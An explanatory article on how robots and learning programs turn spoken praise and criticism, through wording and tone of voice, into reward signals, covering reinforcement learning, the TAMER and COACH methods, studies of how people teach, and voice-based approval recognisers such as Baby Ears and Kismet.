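# Learning from the tone and wording of spoken praise and criticism

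## From a spoken remark to a reward

People who train a robot or talk to a voice assistant comment on its behaviour as they go, with remarks such as "good", "no, not like that" or "oh, great". The words, the tone of voice or both can express a judgement. Researchers in robotics and machine learning have worked for more than two decades on turning such remarks into a signal a machine can learn from. The signal is usually a number, high for approval and low for disapproval, which a learning program uses to make the behaviour being judged more or less likely. *Evaluative feedback* is a remark or signal that indicates how good or bad a learner's behaviour was, but not what to do instead.

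*Learning to refine behavior using prosodic feedback*, by Kim and Scassellati, describes a humanoid robot named Nico that adjusted the details of its wave according to the tone of a person's voice. Suppose a robot like this waves and its teacher says "good!" The teacher may have liked the wave's speed, its width, or the fact that the robot waved at all, or may still have been responding to the previous wave. Working out which earlier action a remark is about is called *credit assignment*. The learning program also needs a value for how much one "good!" should change the way the robot waves next time.

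### Why use speech

A learning program needs a numerical goal. A video game's score can serve as one, but a suitable number is much harder to find in a home. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe a robot that has just arrived in a new household, where it has to put things away where the owners like them and drop habits that annoy them. They point out that in many real problems, writing a valid formula for the goal is as hard as solving the problem. The owners can't write the formula either, but they can recognize a badly stacked cupboard and will probably say something about it.

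Teachers could give feedback with two buttons marked plus and minus, and some well-known training methods use such input. Speech is easier for the teacher. Breazeal and Aryananda (2002), in *Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech*, call the voice a "natural and intuitive training signal" and argue that people need no extra training to use it because they are already experts in social interaction. The robotics case study *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* similarly aims to let "technically unskilled users" adapt a robot's behaviour to their liking. Speech also leaves the teacher's hands free, which matters when teaching a task such as washing up. The voice can also convey degrees of praise, since a person can murmur "good" or shout it, and Breazeal and Aryananda expected teachers to repeat their praise until they felt that it had come across strongly enough.

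The human feedback used to train language models has mostly consisted of people picking the better of two outputs, which Metz and colleagues regard as a very limited way to express a judgement. Speech conveys more, though people don't intend much of it as teaching. Metz and colleagues report a common distinction between explicit feedback, which a person gives consciously, and implicit feedback, such as a facial expression or talk that is not directed at the learner. A single "no" can be both, because the teacher chooses the word but may not notice the irritation in her voice. It therefore takes much more interpretation than a button press.

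### Reinforcement learning

Most systems that learn from praise and criticism use *reinforcement learning*, a family of methods in which a program, called the *agent*, learns by trying actions and tracking the results. At each step the agent is in some situation, the *state*, picks an *action*, and receives a number, the *reward*. The agent's rule for choosing an action in each state is its *policy*, and learning means changing the policy to maximize the total reward over time.

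One wave leaves the waving robot's situation much as it was, so "over time" hardly matters here. The program can keep an estimate of how much the teacher likes each way of waving and revise it after every remark. A common rule moves the old estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards the latest number. Suppose the estimate for slow, wide waves is 0.2, "good!" counts as 1, and the fraction is one tenth. The estimate then rises to 0.28, and twenty such remarks in a row would bring it to about 0.90. A larger fraction speeds this up, but it also gives more weight to every remark that the program misreads. With a fraction of one half, a single "good!" misread as "no" and counted as −1 would lower the estimate from 0.2 to −0.4. Even after reading many remarks correctly, the program may not know whether the teacher would have preferred a quick, narrow wave, so it has to try something different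 now and then.

Most tasks do have a future, and there the agent has to weigh later rewards against immediate ones. A *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, multiplies each reward once for every step that it lies ahead, so that a series of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on is worth

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) gives the example of a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, with which a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent takes 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it takes 17. Discounting therefore encourages the agent to reach the reward sooner. At γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. Murphy calculates that a discount factor of 0.95 is equivalent to looking about two seconds ahead for a robot that acts ten times a second.

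The *value* of a state, V(s), is the discounted total that the agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows its policy. Q(s,a) is the total that it can expect if it takes one particular action a first and follows the policy after that. The difference between them is the *advantage*:

A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s)

The advantage is positive when an action is better than the policy's average action in the same situation, and negative when it is worse.

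A small game shows how advantage differs from reward. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (Knierim, Jain and colleagues, 2024) uses a grid on which a robot must pick up a nut and take it to a squirrel while avoiding three bombs. The robot can move up, down, left or right, and it loses one point every time step. Suppose, for illustration, that delivery earns 10 points, that there is no discounting, and that the robot already has the nut and is four steps from the squirrel in a straight line. If it goes straight there, it ends with 10 − 4 = 6 points. If it steps sideways first, the trip takes six steps and it ends with 4. Now suppose the policy chooses between these two moves with equal probability on this square, and afterwards takes a shortest route that does not cross the square again. The value of the square is then 5. The step towards the squirrel has an advantage of +1 and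 the sideways step has an advantage of −1, although both have the same immediate reward, −1.

A teacher would most likely say "yes" to the forward step. That "yes" is wrong as a report of the immediate reward, because the step lost a point, but right as a report of the advantage. Knierim and colleagues take up an earlier suggestion that advantage may be the better quantity to compare with people's social signals, and they compute it against the best possible policy instead of the learner's current one. By this measure, the best step scores 0 and any worse step scores below 0. What teachers have in mind is a separate question, and some researchers have built learning rules that assume particular answers to it.

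### Wording and prosody

Breazeal and Aryananda write that speech contains information about who is speaking, what the person said, and how the person said it. The *sentiment* of what the person said is how positive or negative the wording is, usually on a scale from −1 to +1. A program can estimate sentiment from a written transcript, scoring "excellent" near +1 and "terrible" near −1.

*Prosody* is how something is said, apart from the words: the pitch, loudness, timing and voice quality. *The Sound of Emotional Prosody* (Larrouy-Maestri, Poeppel and Pell, 2024) defines it as "the sound properties of vocal expressions". The rise and fall of the pitch over an utterance is its *pitch contour*. Prosody is hard to interpret because it serves several purposes at once. A rise at the end can turn a statement into a question, so "good?" may be a request for confirmation, whereas "good!" is praise.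 Stress on one word can change what a sentence means. A program that tries to identify the speaker's feelings has to separate their effects on pitch and timing from these grammatical effects.

Psychologists often describe a feeling by its *valence* and *arousal*. In the standard scheme, set out in *There is no happiness in positive affect* (LaRowe, Connell Bohlen and Williams, 2024), valence runs from pleasure to displeasure and arousal from alert to sleepy. Excitement is pleasant and high in arousal, while relaxation is pleasant and low. Distress is unpleasant and high in arousal, while feeling sluggish is unpleasant and low. Valence describes the feeling a person expresses and sentiment describes the wording, so the two can differ. Someone who says "oh, great" in a flat voice as a glass hits the floor has used a positive word to express an unpleasant feeling.

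*Looking for Affect in Spontaneous Finnish Speech through Linguistic Interpretability* (Lahtinen, Mustanoja and Räsänen, 2026) summarises earlier research finding that listeners judge arousal mainly from how a person speaks, and valence more from what the person says. Breazeal and Aryananda give a physiological account that fits this. Fear, anger and joy all rouse the same part of the nervous system and make speech faster, louder and higher-pitched, while tiredness, boredom and sadness make it slower and lower-pitched. A listener can therefore tell from a shout that the speaker is worked up, but much less reliably whether the speaker is delighted or furious.

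This division is awkward for a learner because valence determines whether the reward is positive or negative, while arousal can at best help with its size, and a mistake about the sign does more harm. A system that uses only the voice therefore faces the harder part of the problem. But the division is a matter of degree. Lahtinen and colleagues also cite evidence that the audio-only systems that best predict valence have implicitly learned something about the wording from the sound.

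### Judging, instructing and describing

A useful remark can evaluate, instruct or describe. *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) builds a formal model on this distinction. In the model, an evaluation, such as "good job", refers to what the learner just did. An instruction, such as "turn left", refers to an action the learner should take or should have taken. A description, such as "blue ones are bad", refers to features like colour or place, and describes something about the world or the speaker's tastes.

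These kinds of remark differ in how much they leave the learner to work out. An instruction gives the correct action for one situation. A description can apply to many situations, including new ones. After hearing "blue ones are bad", the robot can avoid a blue object it has never been near. An evaluation leaves more to work out, since "no" rules out only one action and "good" does not show whether another action would be better. But a person can give an evaluation quickly and without knowing how to do the task.

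Mistaking one kind of feedback for another can reverse the signal. Sumers and colleagues list the remark "Top left would have been better", which gets the same strongly positive sentiment score as "Keep it up excellent". The approval applies to a route the learner did not take, so a program that treated the remark as evaluative feedback would reward the choice the teacher was criticizing.

### From reaction to behaviour

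Metz and colleagues describe learning from feedback as a process in which a person watches an agent act, the system measures something about the person's response and translates the measurement into a form it can learn from, and the agent then adjusts its policy. When the feedback is spoken praise or criticism, an error can enter at each of these four steps.

1. A person reacts to what the learner has done. The remark may be no verdict on that action at all, because people are also polite, ironic, tired or busy thinking about something else.
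2. A recogniser, which is a program that takes in the sound or a transcript of it, puts a label on the remark, such as "approval". It can choose the wrong label, and for the voice this is likely to go on happening, since Larrouy-Maestri and colleagues conclude that after decades of research the mapping between sound and emotion is still unclear.
3. A rule turns the label into a number and credits the number to some action. It can get the size wrong or credit the wrong action.
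4. A learner changes its policy so as to collect more of these numbers. It can end up with behaviour that draws pleased remarks and does the job badly.

In the waving example, the teacher says "good!", the recogniser outputs "approval", and the rule converts this to +1 and credits it to the last wave. The estimate for that kind of wave then rises from 0.2 to 0.28. *Training a Robot via Human Feedback* calls the number at the third link "human reward". Many systems add a *reward model* at this point. This model is trained to score behaviour, and its scores serve as the reward, so the person does not have to comment on every action.

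Poor timing does the most harm at the third link. Breazeal and Aryananda estimated that people tolerate a delay of perhaps a second before the robot responds, and warned that with longer delays the praise may strengthen the wrong action. Even with a one-second delay, a robot that acts ten times a second has taken ten more actions by the time "good!" reaches the learner.

At the second link, some mistakes do more harm than others. If "no" should count as −1 and the recogniser takes it for neutral speech, the learner gets a reward of 0 and misses a lesson. If the recogniser takes it for praise, the learner gets +1 and learns the opposite of what the teacher meant. Breazeal and Aryananda therefore wanted a recogniser that would err towards neutral. They also had their robot, Kismet, show through its face, voice and posture how it had classified each remark, so that a teacher who saw the wrong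 expression could repeat the remark.

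## How people praise and criticise a learner

Researchers who watched people teach found that teachers praise actions the learner has not taken yet, and that they praise a beginner for a step that would annoy them in an expert. Both habits break assumptions of standard reinforcement learning, in which a fixed rule gives the same action in the same situation the same reward throughout training, and rewards only what the learner has already done. Early systems that learned from people had treated a person's judgements as one more source of this kind of reward.

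### Teaching a simulated robot to bake

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie's kitchen contains flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a tray. The robot can move between the shelf, table and oven, pick up and put down objects, and use one object on another. The task has about 10,000 states, with two to seven possible actions in each.

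Participants dragged the mouse up to send Sophie a positive message and down to send a negative one, on a scale from +1 to −1. They could also click on an object to show that the message was about it, but they could not give orders. The instructions described all of these messages as feedback. Sophie was controlled by an ordinary reinforcement learner with a discount factor of 0.75, which treated every message as reward for what had just happened and ignored which object the person had clicked. Participants trained Sophie for as long as they liked, and all but one succeeded. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the baking the robot could then do alone.

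Many of them used the messages to direct Sophie's next move. For eight of the 18, fewer than half of the object messages concerned the object that Sophie had last used. Thomaz and colleagues also looked at positive messages about an empty bowl on the shelf Sophie was facing. The robot had done nothing with the bowl to praise, so the only sensible reading was "use this next". Fifteen people sent messages like this about the empty bowl or tray, and the program treated these messages as praise for its previous move.

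On average, 69.8% of the messages were also positive. Sophie's improvement alone does not explain this, because most participants already favoured positive messages in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people may have been trying to motivate the robot, and several participants said in interviews that they thought it would learn better from positive feedback. People may also have given up on criticism because it seemed to do nothing, since the program revised its estimates after a negative message but did not visibly react. Thomaz and colleagues planned to test this with a version of Sophie that would undo its last action, if possible, after each criticism.

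The researchers had expected people to tire and comment less as training went on. Instead, participants sent 0.77 messages per action on average, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of the session until many were sending about one per action. Participants said that realising their feedback was working, even though the robot did not respond at once, encouraged them to give more. Their use of object messages fell. Many people tried them early on, decided that they "did not seem to be working", and stopped. They were right, since the program made no use of the objects. As participants learned about the robot, the meaning of their feedback changed during the session.

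### Speaking to a robot

In *How people talk when teaching a robot*, Kim, Leyzberg and colleagues (2008) studied the voices of people talking to a robotic dinosaur as it chose toy buildings to knock down. The sessions were one-to-one and unscripted. Participants varied their vocal input according to how well the dinosaur had done so far. They spoke before it had finished an action, and they used intensely emotional voices without being prompted. Kim and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning usually assumes a reward that is *stationary* (the rule behind it stays the same over time) and *path-independent* (the reward for a step does not depend on how the learner got there). The vocal feedback they recorded contradicts both assumptions.

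Kim and colleagues sort remarks by when people make them. *Direction* comes before the learner acts, *guidance* comes while the learner is showing what it intends to do, and *feedback* comes after it has finished. The same warm "yes!" can occur at any of these moments. If a robot dinosaur is still leaning towards a building when the teacher says "yes!", the teacher is approving the choice it is about to make, and a program that searches only completed actions will link the remark to the wrong one. Even perfect recognition of the approval does not solve this, because the missing information is about the robot's movements and how they looked to the teacher.

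People are much less expressive in some other settings. For *Understanding Acoustic Patterns of Human Teachers Demonstrating Manipulation Tasks to Robots* (2022), Saran, Desai and colleagues recorded 20 students showing a Sawyer robot arm how to open a box and cut up a wooden banana, and analysed 18 of the students. Each student demonstrated each task both by doing it while the robot watched and by moving the robot's arm through it. Saran and colleagues asked half of the students to narrate and told the other half only that the robot could watch and listen.

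The students who were asked to narrate talked for 90% of the time while doing the task themselves and for 72% of the time while moving the arm. The others talked for 58% and 28% of the time, respectively. People often fell silent while they struggled to move the arm. Most of the speech sounded ordinary. Annotators heard frustration in about 2% of the time that people spent moving the arm, encouragement in about 3% and surprise in under 4%. They heard no frustration in the group that was not asked to narrate, although errors took up a fifth of the time that this group spent moving the arm, so a learner could not have safely interpreted these teachers' silence as satisfaction.

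The contrast with the dinosaur sessions may come from the robots, since people may well talk differently to a toy animal than to an industrial arm. It may also come from the teachers' roles. The dinosaur's teachers were judging a learner, while the arm's teachers were busy with their own performance, so an "oops!" in the arm recordings mostly refers to the teacher's own slip. A program should not treat that "oops!" as criticism of the robot, but could still use it as a sign that this part of the demonstration is not worth copying. Saran and colleagues found that a classifier using audio features detected errors better than guessing did, and that sound and video together worked better than either alone. They found no significant difference in the variety of concepts people expressed in words, whether or not something was going wrong, but the voice did differ in some respects. This is some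 evidence for using more than the transcript, although the measure of meaning was coarse and the sample small.

### Praise as a message

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) tested whether a learner's past changes how people rate a single step. Participants trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. In the first two rounds, the dog was either "bad" and walked straight through the green, "alright" and took a safe detour, or "good" and took the shortest safe route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Participants rated each step from −50 (scolding and electric shocks) to 50 (praise and treats).

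People with a formerly bad dog gave the first step of that last detour a median rating of +24. The median was −23.5 among people whose dog had always taken the detour and −18 among people whose dog had earlier taken the best route. The step, starting tile and goal were the same in all three cases. A program that averaged these ratings to estimate how good the step was would get a number close to zero, even though each teacher had a clear opinion.

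In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) describe a two-year-old whose parents give him candy for using the toilet. He could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be correct because his parents rewarded it. If the candy is an incentive, the parents have to set the rewards so that a child who collects as many as possible ends up behaving well, whereas if it is a message, they only have to mark what is right.

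Only a task with several steps can separate these accounts. Ho and colleagues asked people to train dogs to walk along a garden path and into a house. A teacher who uses praise to mark what is right will praise every correct step. A teacher who uses it as a reward has to be sparing with the early steps, because a dog seeking rewards could otherwise get more by walking in circles than by going indoors. In the first experiment, 39 people rated 24 separate moves, each by a different dog, and 36 of them over-rewarded the early steps in this way, even by their own judgement of what a dog would find worthwhile. When the scale offered only physical treatment, from shocks to biscuits, 36 of 40 people did this, and when it offered only scolding and praise, 35 of 40 did, so the finding seems to carry over to verbal approval.

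In a later experiment, 180 people taught dogs run by programs that learned from their feedback. Some programs maximized reward, and others treated the feedback as a message. Both kinds of dog learned to stay on the path, but only those that treated feedback as a message also reliably learned to go into the house. The teachers did not cut back their praise when a reward-maximizing dog exploited it. The reward-maximizing programs did learn the task in simulations, where an artificial teacher, unlike the people, rewarded them mainly for reaching the house.

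What a learner should infer from praise therefore differs between the two accounts. For a reward maximizer, the hundredth "good" is worth as much as the first. A learner that treats praise as a message asks which behaviour the teacher is aiming at, and Ho and colleagues model this with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence. If π\* is a possible target behaviour, and the teacher has given feedback fᵢ to action aᵢ in state sᵢ, then

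P(π\* | history) ∝ P(π\*) × P(f₁ | s₁, a₁, π\*) × P(f₂ | s₂, a₂, π\*) × …

The first factor on the right is how likely the learner initially thought this target was. Each of the others is the chance that the teacher would have reacted as she did if this were the target. Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want cups on the top shelf or the bottom one. She says "good" 90% of the time when the robot does what she wants and, out of politeness, 20% of the time when it doesn't. If she says "good" after the robot puts a cup on the top shelf, the probability that she wants cups there rises from 50% to 82%. A second "good" for the top shelf raises it to 95%. The robot then has little left to learn, and it gains nothing by fetching more cups to hear the word again.

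People on the receiving end seem to reason similarly. *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference* (Sarin, Ho and colleagues, 2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment to work as well as a harmful one, provided it gets the message across.

Praise can mean something other than "that was the right move". When Ho and colleagues grouped the 39 people in their first experiment by their patterns of feedback, 15 fell into a group that praised correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 judged where the dog was instead of how it moved, and praised it for being on the path even when it was walking the wrong way. Their "good" meant something like "you're allowed there". They may have been teaching in stages, starting with "stay on the path". The experiment also gives some reason to doubt that people always lean towards praise, because these 39 used rewards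 and punishments about equally. However, they were judging isolated moves by dogs they would never see again, whereas Sophie's teachers spent a whole session with one learner.

### TAMER: predicting what the teacher will say

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, a learning method based on the idea that a teacher's feedback already takes the future into account. A teacher who says "good" when a robot turns towards the door is thinking of where the turn will lead. The learner therefore doesn't need to add up later rewards. It can treat the remark as a label on recent behaviour and learn from examples to predict such labels.

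TAMER keeps a model Ĥ(s,a) of the feedback that the teacher would give for action a in state s. When feedback h arrives, it computes the error and nudges the model towards the feedback. For the linear model that Knox and Stone used, with a list of weights w and a list of features φ(s,a) that describe the situation and the action, the update is

w ← w + α × [h − Ĥ(s,a)] × φ(s,a)

where α is a small step size. It then picks the action with the highest prediction. Since this looks no further than the next remark, it amounts to reinforcement learning with a discount factor of 0. When the teacher is silent TAMER changes nothing, because the teacher may have stopped paying attention or may be content.

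Knox and Stone argue that a learner that always picks the action with the highest prediction can still explore, because the teacher criticises a bad action until its prediction falls below that of another action, which the learner then tries. But if teachers praise more than they criticise, as Sophie's did, and every untried action starts with a prediction of 0, then a "good" for a mediocre first attempt can keep the learner repeating that action instead of trying others.

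TAMER also has to match each remark to the action it is about. In *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, the version used on the robot Nexi treats a reaction as coming between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds after the behaviour it refers to, with every delay in that range equally likely. It divides the feedback among the actions in that window in proportion to how much of the window each one fills. If Nexi started turning half a second before the teacher's "good" arrived, the window would cover the last 0.3 seconds of the previous action and the first 0.3 seconds of the turn, so each would get half of the credit. For a robot that acts ten times a second, the same "good" would be split among six actions.

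Even this was not enough on a real robot, because Nexi's motors took time to respond. A turn could begin in the software before anyone could see it, and the trainer's reward then went to the wrong action. The researchers made turns last 2.5 seconds and other actions 1.5 seconds so that a person could see which action was under way. They also had the robot repeat its previous action whenever predictions were tied, so that it changed course less often. The first author then taught Nexi five behaviours, including walking up to an object and keeping a conversational distance from it. Nearly all the failed sessions failed because the trainer misjudged what the robot was doing or sensing. Spoken feedback carries a similar timing risk because remarks take time to say. A system should date a remark from the moment the teacher starts to speak. If it uses the moment the recogniser finishes, the window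 will shift onto later actions.

A window that covers only the time before a remark also can't handle some early remarks. It works for "yes, yes" in the middle of a long turn, because the turn already fills the window, but not for praise of the empty bowl on Sophie's shelf, which is meant to guide her next action. Thomaz and colleagues planned to give guidance its own mouse button, so that the program would try to choose an action involving the object the person had pointed out. A listener has no such button and has to work out from the words and timing whether a remark refers to what came before or what should come next.

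### COACH: feedback as a comparison

TAMER assumes that a given action deserves a set amount of praise. Knox and Stone already suspected that teachers raise their standards as the learner improves, and they called for a model that could adapt to this change. MacGlashan and colleagues modelled the change directly, proposing that people's feedback approximates the advantage, which is how much better or worse an action is than following the learner's current policy.

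This explains several habits of teachers. They praise big improvements strongly. They praise a mediocre action while the learner usually does worse and criticise it once the learner usually does better, as with the formerly bad and formerly good dogs. They also praise an action less as the learner comes to choose it every time, because the value of the situation approaches the value of that action and the difference between them shrinks to zero.

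The learning rule, Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans or COACH, changes the policy directly. If θ stands for the adjustable numbers that define the policy, and π(s,a) is the probability of choosing action a in state s, then feedback f leads to the change

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

The gradient ∇π(s,a) is the direction in which to adjust θ to make the action more likely. Positive feedback moves the policy in that direction, and negative feedback moves it the opposite way. Frequent actions collect more remarks, and dividing by π(s,a) compensates for this. MacGlashan and colleagues show that if the feedback equals the advantage, repeated small changes of this kind lead to a policy that no small adjustment can improve. The result also holds if the teacher adds the same bonus to every action in a given situation, so a teacher who is equally encouraging about everything makes learning noisier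 but does not bias it.

For real-time use, COACH credits a remark to the action the robot took a fixed number of steps earlier and, with decreasing weight, to the actions before that. This decreasing record of past actions is called an *eligibility trace*. On a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds, the delay was six steps, about 0.2 seconds. The trainer used a game controller to send −1, +1 or +4. For −1 and +1, the weight shrank by 5% per step, so an action one second further back got about a fifth of the credit. For +4, it shrank by only 0.01% per step, so an action two minutes further back still got about 70%. In effect, the trainer could use +1 to praise what the robot had just done or +4 to praise its whole performance.

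The following numbers are made up, but they are based on something that happened with the TurtleBot. The robot should stay still when it sees a ball. Its teacher was enthusiastic at first and said "good" four times in quick succession, which the program added up to +4. Now the robot stays still again, and the teacher, who now expects this, says "good" once, which counts as +1. Both learners use a step size of 0.5.

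| | Before the remark | After one "good" (+1) | What the robot does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | predicts 4 for staying, 3 for moving forward | predicts 4 + 0.5 × (1 − 4) = 2.5 for staying, still 3 for moving | moves forward |
| COACH | stays with probability 80% | stays with probability 83% | most likely stays |

TAMER predicted 4 and received 1, so the remark lowered its estimate for the action. With COACH, any positive remark makes the action more likely. (The COACH figure assumes a common kind of policy with one preference number per action.) MacGlashan and colleagues deliberately produced TAMER's failure in a robot. It had correctly stayed still, but moved forward after they rewarded it once for staying. In their comparison, COACH learned all five behaviours tested, each in under two minutes, and TAMER learned three. However, the trainer was one of the researchers and used the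 strategies that COACH was designed for.

Treating the remark as criticism, as TAMER does, can be reasonable, because a teacher who usually exclaims "excellent!" and now murmurs "good" may well be less pleased. COACH misses this because it never treats faint praise as criticism. The right rule depends on whether the teacher's praise weakened because the action was worse or because she had got used to seeing it.

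Real teachers' feedback also departs from the advantage. In the second dog-training experiment of Ho and colleagues, the dog performed the whole route perfectly for seven consecutive days. By then the advantage of each correct step was zero, but people still gave those steps about 0.43, on a scale where 0.5 was marked "good dog". For dogs that always took the detour, the detour's advantage was also zero because it was what they usually did, yet people criticised it quite firmly. People seem to compare a learner partly with its own past and partly with what they want from it. The leftover praise has little effect on COACH, since its changes become tiny once an action is nearly certain. Still, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey that covers both methods, considers the main theoretical contribution of this line of work to be recognising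 that human feedback is not an ordinary reward.

### Timing and consistency

Some of the variation in human feedback may follow no rule that a learner could use. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) analyses real-time feedback from 50 people who each watched agents play a bowling game, search for treasure and play hide-and-seek. Almost identical stretches of play received very different scores at different moments, even within a single run. A teacher who reacts to improvement would produce some of this variation, but an agent has little time to improve within one run, so part of it probably comes from wandering attention or a drifting sense of the scale. The paper's preference-based method learns which behaviour a person liked better and relies less on the exact scores.

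Researchers may choose the width of the credit window more carefully than they need to. *Feedback Manipulation Regularization* (2026) tested windows of 300, 600 and 1,000 milliseconds on one task, using agents that learn from both recorded examples and feedback. The average success rates were 69%, 71% and 76%. With only five training runs and a spread of more than 40 percentage points within each setting, these differences could easily be chance.

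TAMER and COACH both correct for the teacher's delay. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026) instead treats the delay as information, on the grounds that people step in to correct a robot when its error reaches the limit of what they will tolerate. Someone who lets a robot arm drift ten centimetres off course before saying "no" has shown that five centimetres was acceptable. A learner that only subtracts the reaction time and records a −1 loses this information.

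## Recognising approval and disapproval in a voice

TAMER and COACH start from a number that stands for the teacher's judgement. If the teacher speaks instead of pressing a button, a program first has to work out from the sound whether she was pleased. Two early systems that did this, Baby Ears and the recogniser in the robot Kismet, drew on research into how parents talk to babies. Parents praise and scold babies in exaggerated tones, and babies react to those tones before they know many words.

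### How parents praise and scold babies

*Relating Intonational Pragmatics to the Pitch Realizations of Highly Frequent Words* (Quam, Yuan and Swingley, 2008) summarises a 1989 study in which the psychologist Anne Fernald had mothers speak to their infants to get their attention, to show approval, to comfort them, and to stop them touching something. Each purpose had its own typical sound. *Regulation and Entrainment in Human–Robot Interaction* (Breazeal, 2002) gives an example of each.

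| Purpose | Pitch | Loudness and timing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | high, with an exaggerated rise and fall | stays loud at the peak | "That's a good bo-o-y!" |
| Prohibition | low | loud, in short, abrupt bursts | "No no, baby" |
| Attention | high and rising | loud | "Can you get it?" |
| Comfort | low and falling | quiet and drawn out | "MMMM. Oh, honey" |

Pitch separates praise from scolding quite well, but not from calls for attention, which, like praise, are high and cover a wide range of pitch.

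Babies respond to these melodies even in languages they have never heard. Fernald (1993), in *Approval and disapproval*, played approvals and prohibitions to 120 five-month-olds in English, nonsense English, German, Italian and Japanese. In every language except Japanese, the babies smiled more at approvals and looked unhappy more often at prohibitions. The differences were small, and there were none when the recordings were of English speech to adults. Praise may therefore be hard to recognise from the melody of ordinary adult speech, although a machine may pick up cues that a baby misses.

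Even speech to infants is often plainer than the table suggests. Quam and colleagues measured the pitch of eight common words in about 100 hours of everyday recordings of 16 mothers. About half of the 3,300 instances were flat. "No" was usually flat or falling, and consistently low. "Good" had a rise-fall contour more often than "no" did, but it was flat more often than it rose and fell. The researchers analysed only sentences that the transcribers had ended with a full stop, which probably left out some of the most enthusiastic praise. Still, a recogniser that depends on the rise-fall contour is likely to miss much real approval.

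### Baby Ears

In *Baby Ears*, Slaney and McRoberts (1998) recorded six mothers and six fathers playing with their children, aged 10 to 18 months. They asked the parents to use their voices to keep the children away from "dangerous" objects such as lamps and microphones, so the prohibitions were unscripted. An experimenter sorted 509 utterances into 212 approvals, 149 calls for attention and 148 prohibitions. The program, Baby Ears, then classified them by pitch, loudness and how quickly the timbre of the voice changed, without trying to recognise the words.

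The classifier labelled about 57% of all the utterances correctly, and 65% of those that listeners had rated as strongest. Guessing at random would give 33%, and always answering "approval" would give 42%. Seven untrained adults who heard the same recordings agreed unanimously with the experimenter's label for 79% of them, but they could understand the words. In some of the weaker utterances, the words and the tone did not match, as when a parent said "Nicholas, don't do that" in a soft, pleading voice.

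No single measurement did much better than chance, so the program needed several at once. It also did much better for ten of the twelve parents when Slaney and McRoberts trained it separately on each parent's speech.

### Kismet's recogniser

Breazeal and Aryananda gave Kismet an infant-like appearance partly so that people would talk to it as they talk to babies. They trained its recogniser on 726 utterances from two women who often worked with the robot. Each utterance was an approval, a prohibition, a call for attention, soothing speech or neutral speech. The program tracked the pitch and energy (a measure of loudness) of each utterance and summarised them in a few numbers, such as the mean pitch and the variance of the energy.

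For each class, the program fitted a *Gaussian mixture model*, which describes the training examples as a few overlapping bell-shaped clusters. If x is the list of numbers for one utterance, the model gives it the probability density

p(x) = w₁f(x; φ₁) + w₂f(x; φ₂) + … + wₖf(x; φₖ)

where each f is one cluster, φ stands for the cluster's centre and spread, and the weights w add up to 1. A new utterance goes to the class whose model gives it the highest density.

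Breazeal and Aryananda first tried to separate all five classes in one step, repeatedly training the program on some of the recordings and testing it on the rest. It was right 78.8% of the time with five measurements but only 61.5% with six, probably because 726 examples were too few for a more complicated model. Prohibition was easy to pick out, but approval was hard to tell from attention, so they split the decision into stages and added measurements of the contour's shape, based on Fernald's descriptions.

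| Stage | What it separates | Measurements | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | soothing and quiet neutral speech from everything louder | maximum, range and variance of energy | 93.6% |
| 2, quiet speech | soothing from neutral | length and number of unbroken stretches of pitch, downward slope after the peak, range of energy | 80.3% |
| 2, louder speech | prohibition, neutral speech, and approval or attention | mean and variance of pitch, variance of energy | 92.1% |
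| 3 | approval from attention | variance of pitch, length of the longest rise-fall | 70.5% |

A loud "Good girl!" is classed as louder speech at the first stage. It is then grouped with approval and attention because its pitch is high, and identified as approval by its long rise and fall. For a sharp "Don't do that!", classification ends at the second stage because the pitch is low and the energy varies a lot.

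Breazeal and Aryananda tested the finished recogniser on 371 new utterances from the same two women. It classified 81.94% of them correctly, including 78 of 80 prohibitions (97.5%) and 64 of 84 approvals (76.19%). It misclassified 15 of the other 20 approvals as calls for attention and five as soothing.

A learner also needs to know how far it can trust each label. The program labelled 78 utterances as prohibitions, and all of them were. It labelled 88 as approvals, but 24 of those were something else, including 21 calls for attention. A robot that treated every approval label as a reward would have taken those 21 calls as rewards.

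The researchers then brought in five women who had not helped to train the recogniser, and who spoke to Kismet in English, Russian, French, German or Indonesian. They asked each woman to praise, scold and soothe the robot, to get its attention, and to signal when she felt it had understood. An observer labelled the resulting 266 utterances and rated how strongly each came across.

The recogniser did well on strong expressions, identifying 14 of 18 approvals and 20 of 23 prohibitions. It identified 8 of 20 approvals and 12 of 36 prohibitions of medium strength, and 1 of 14 and 6 of 20 weak ones. Across all strengths, it recognised 23 of 52 approvals and 38 of 79 prohibitions. Breazeal and Aryananda concluded that it "performs very well" on new speakers, but this holds only for strong expressions, which made up less than a third of the praise and scolding. These women were also trying to get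 a reaction from the robot, and often exaggerated more when they failed, so the recogniser might well do worse with a teacher who was busy with something else.

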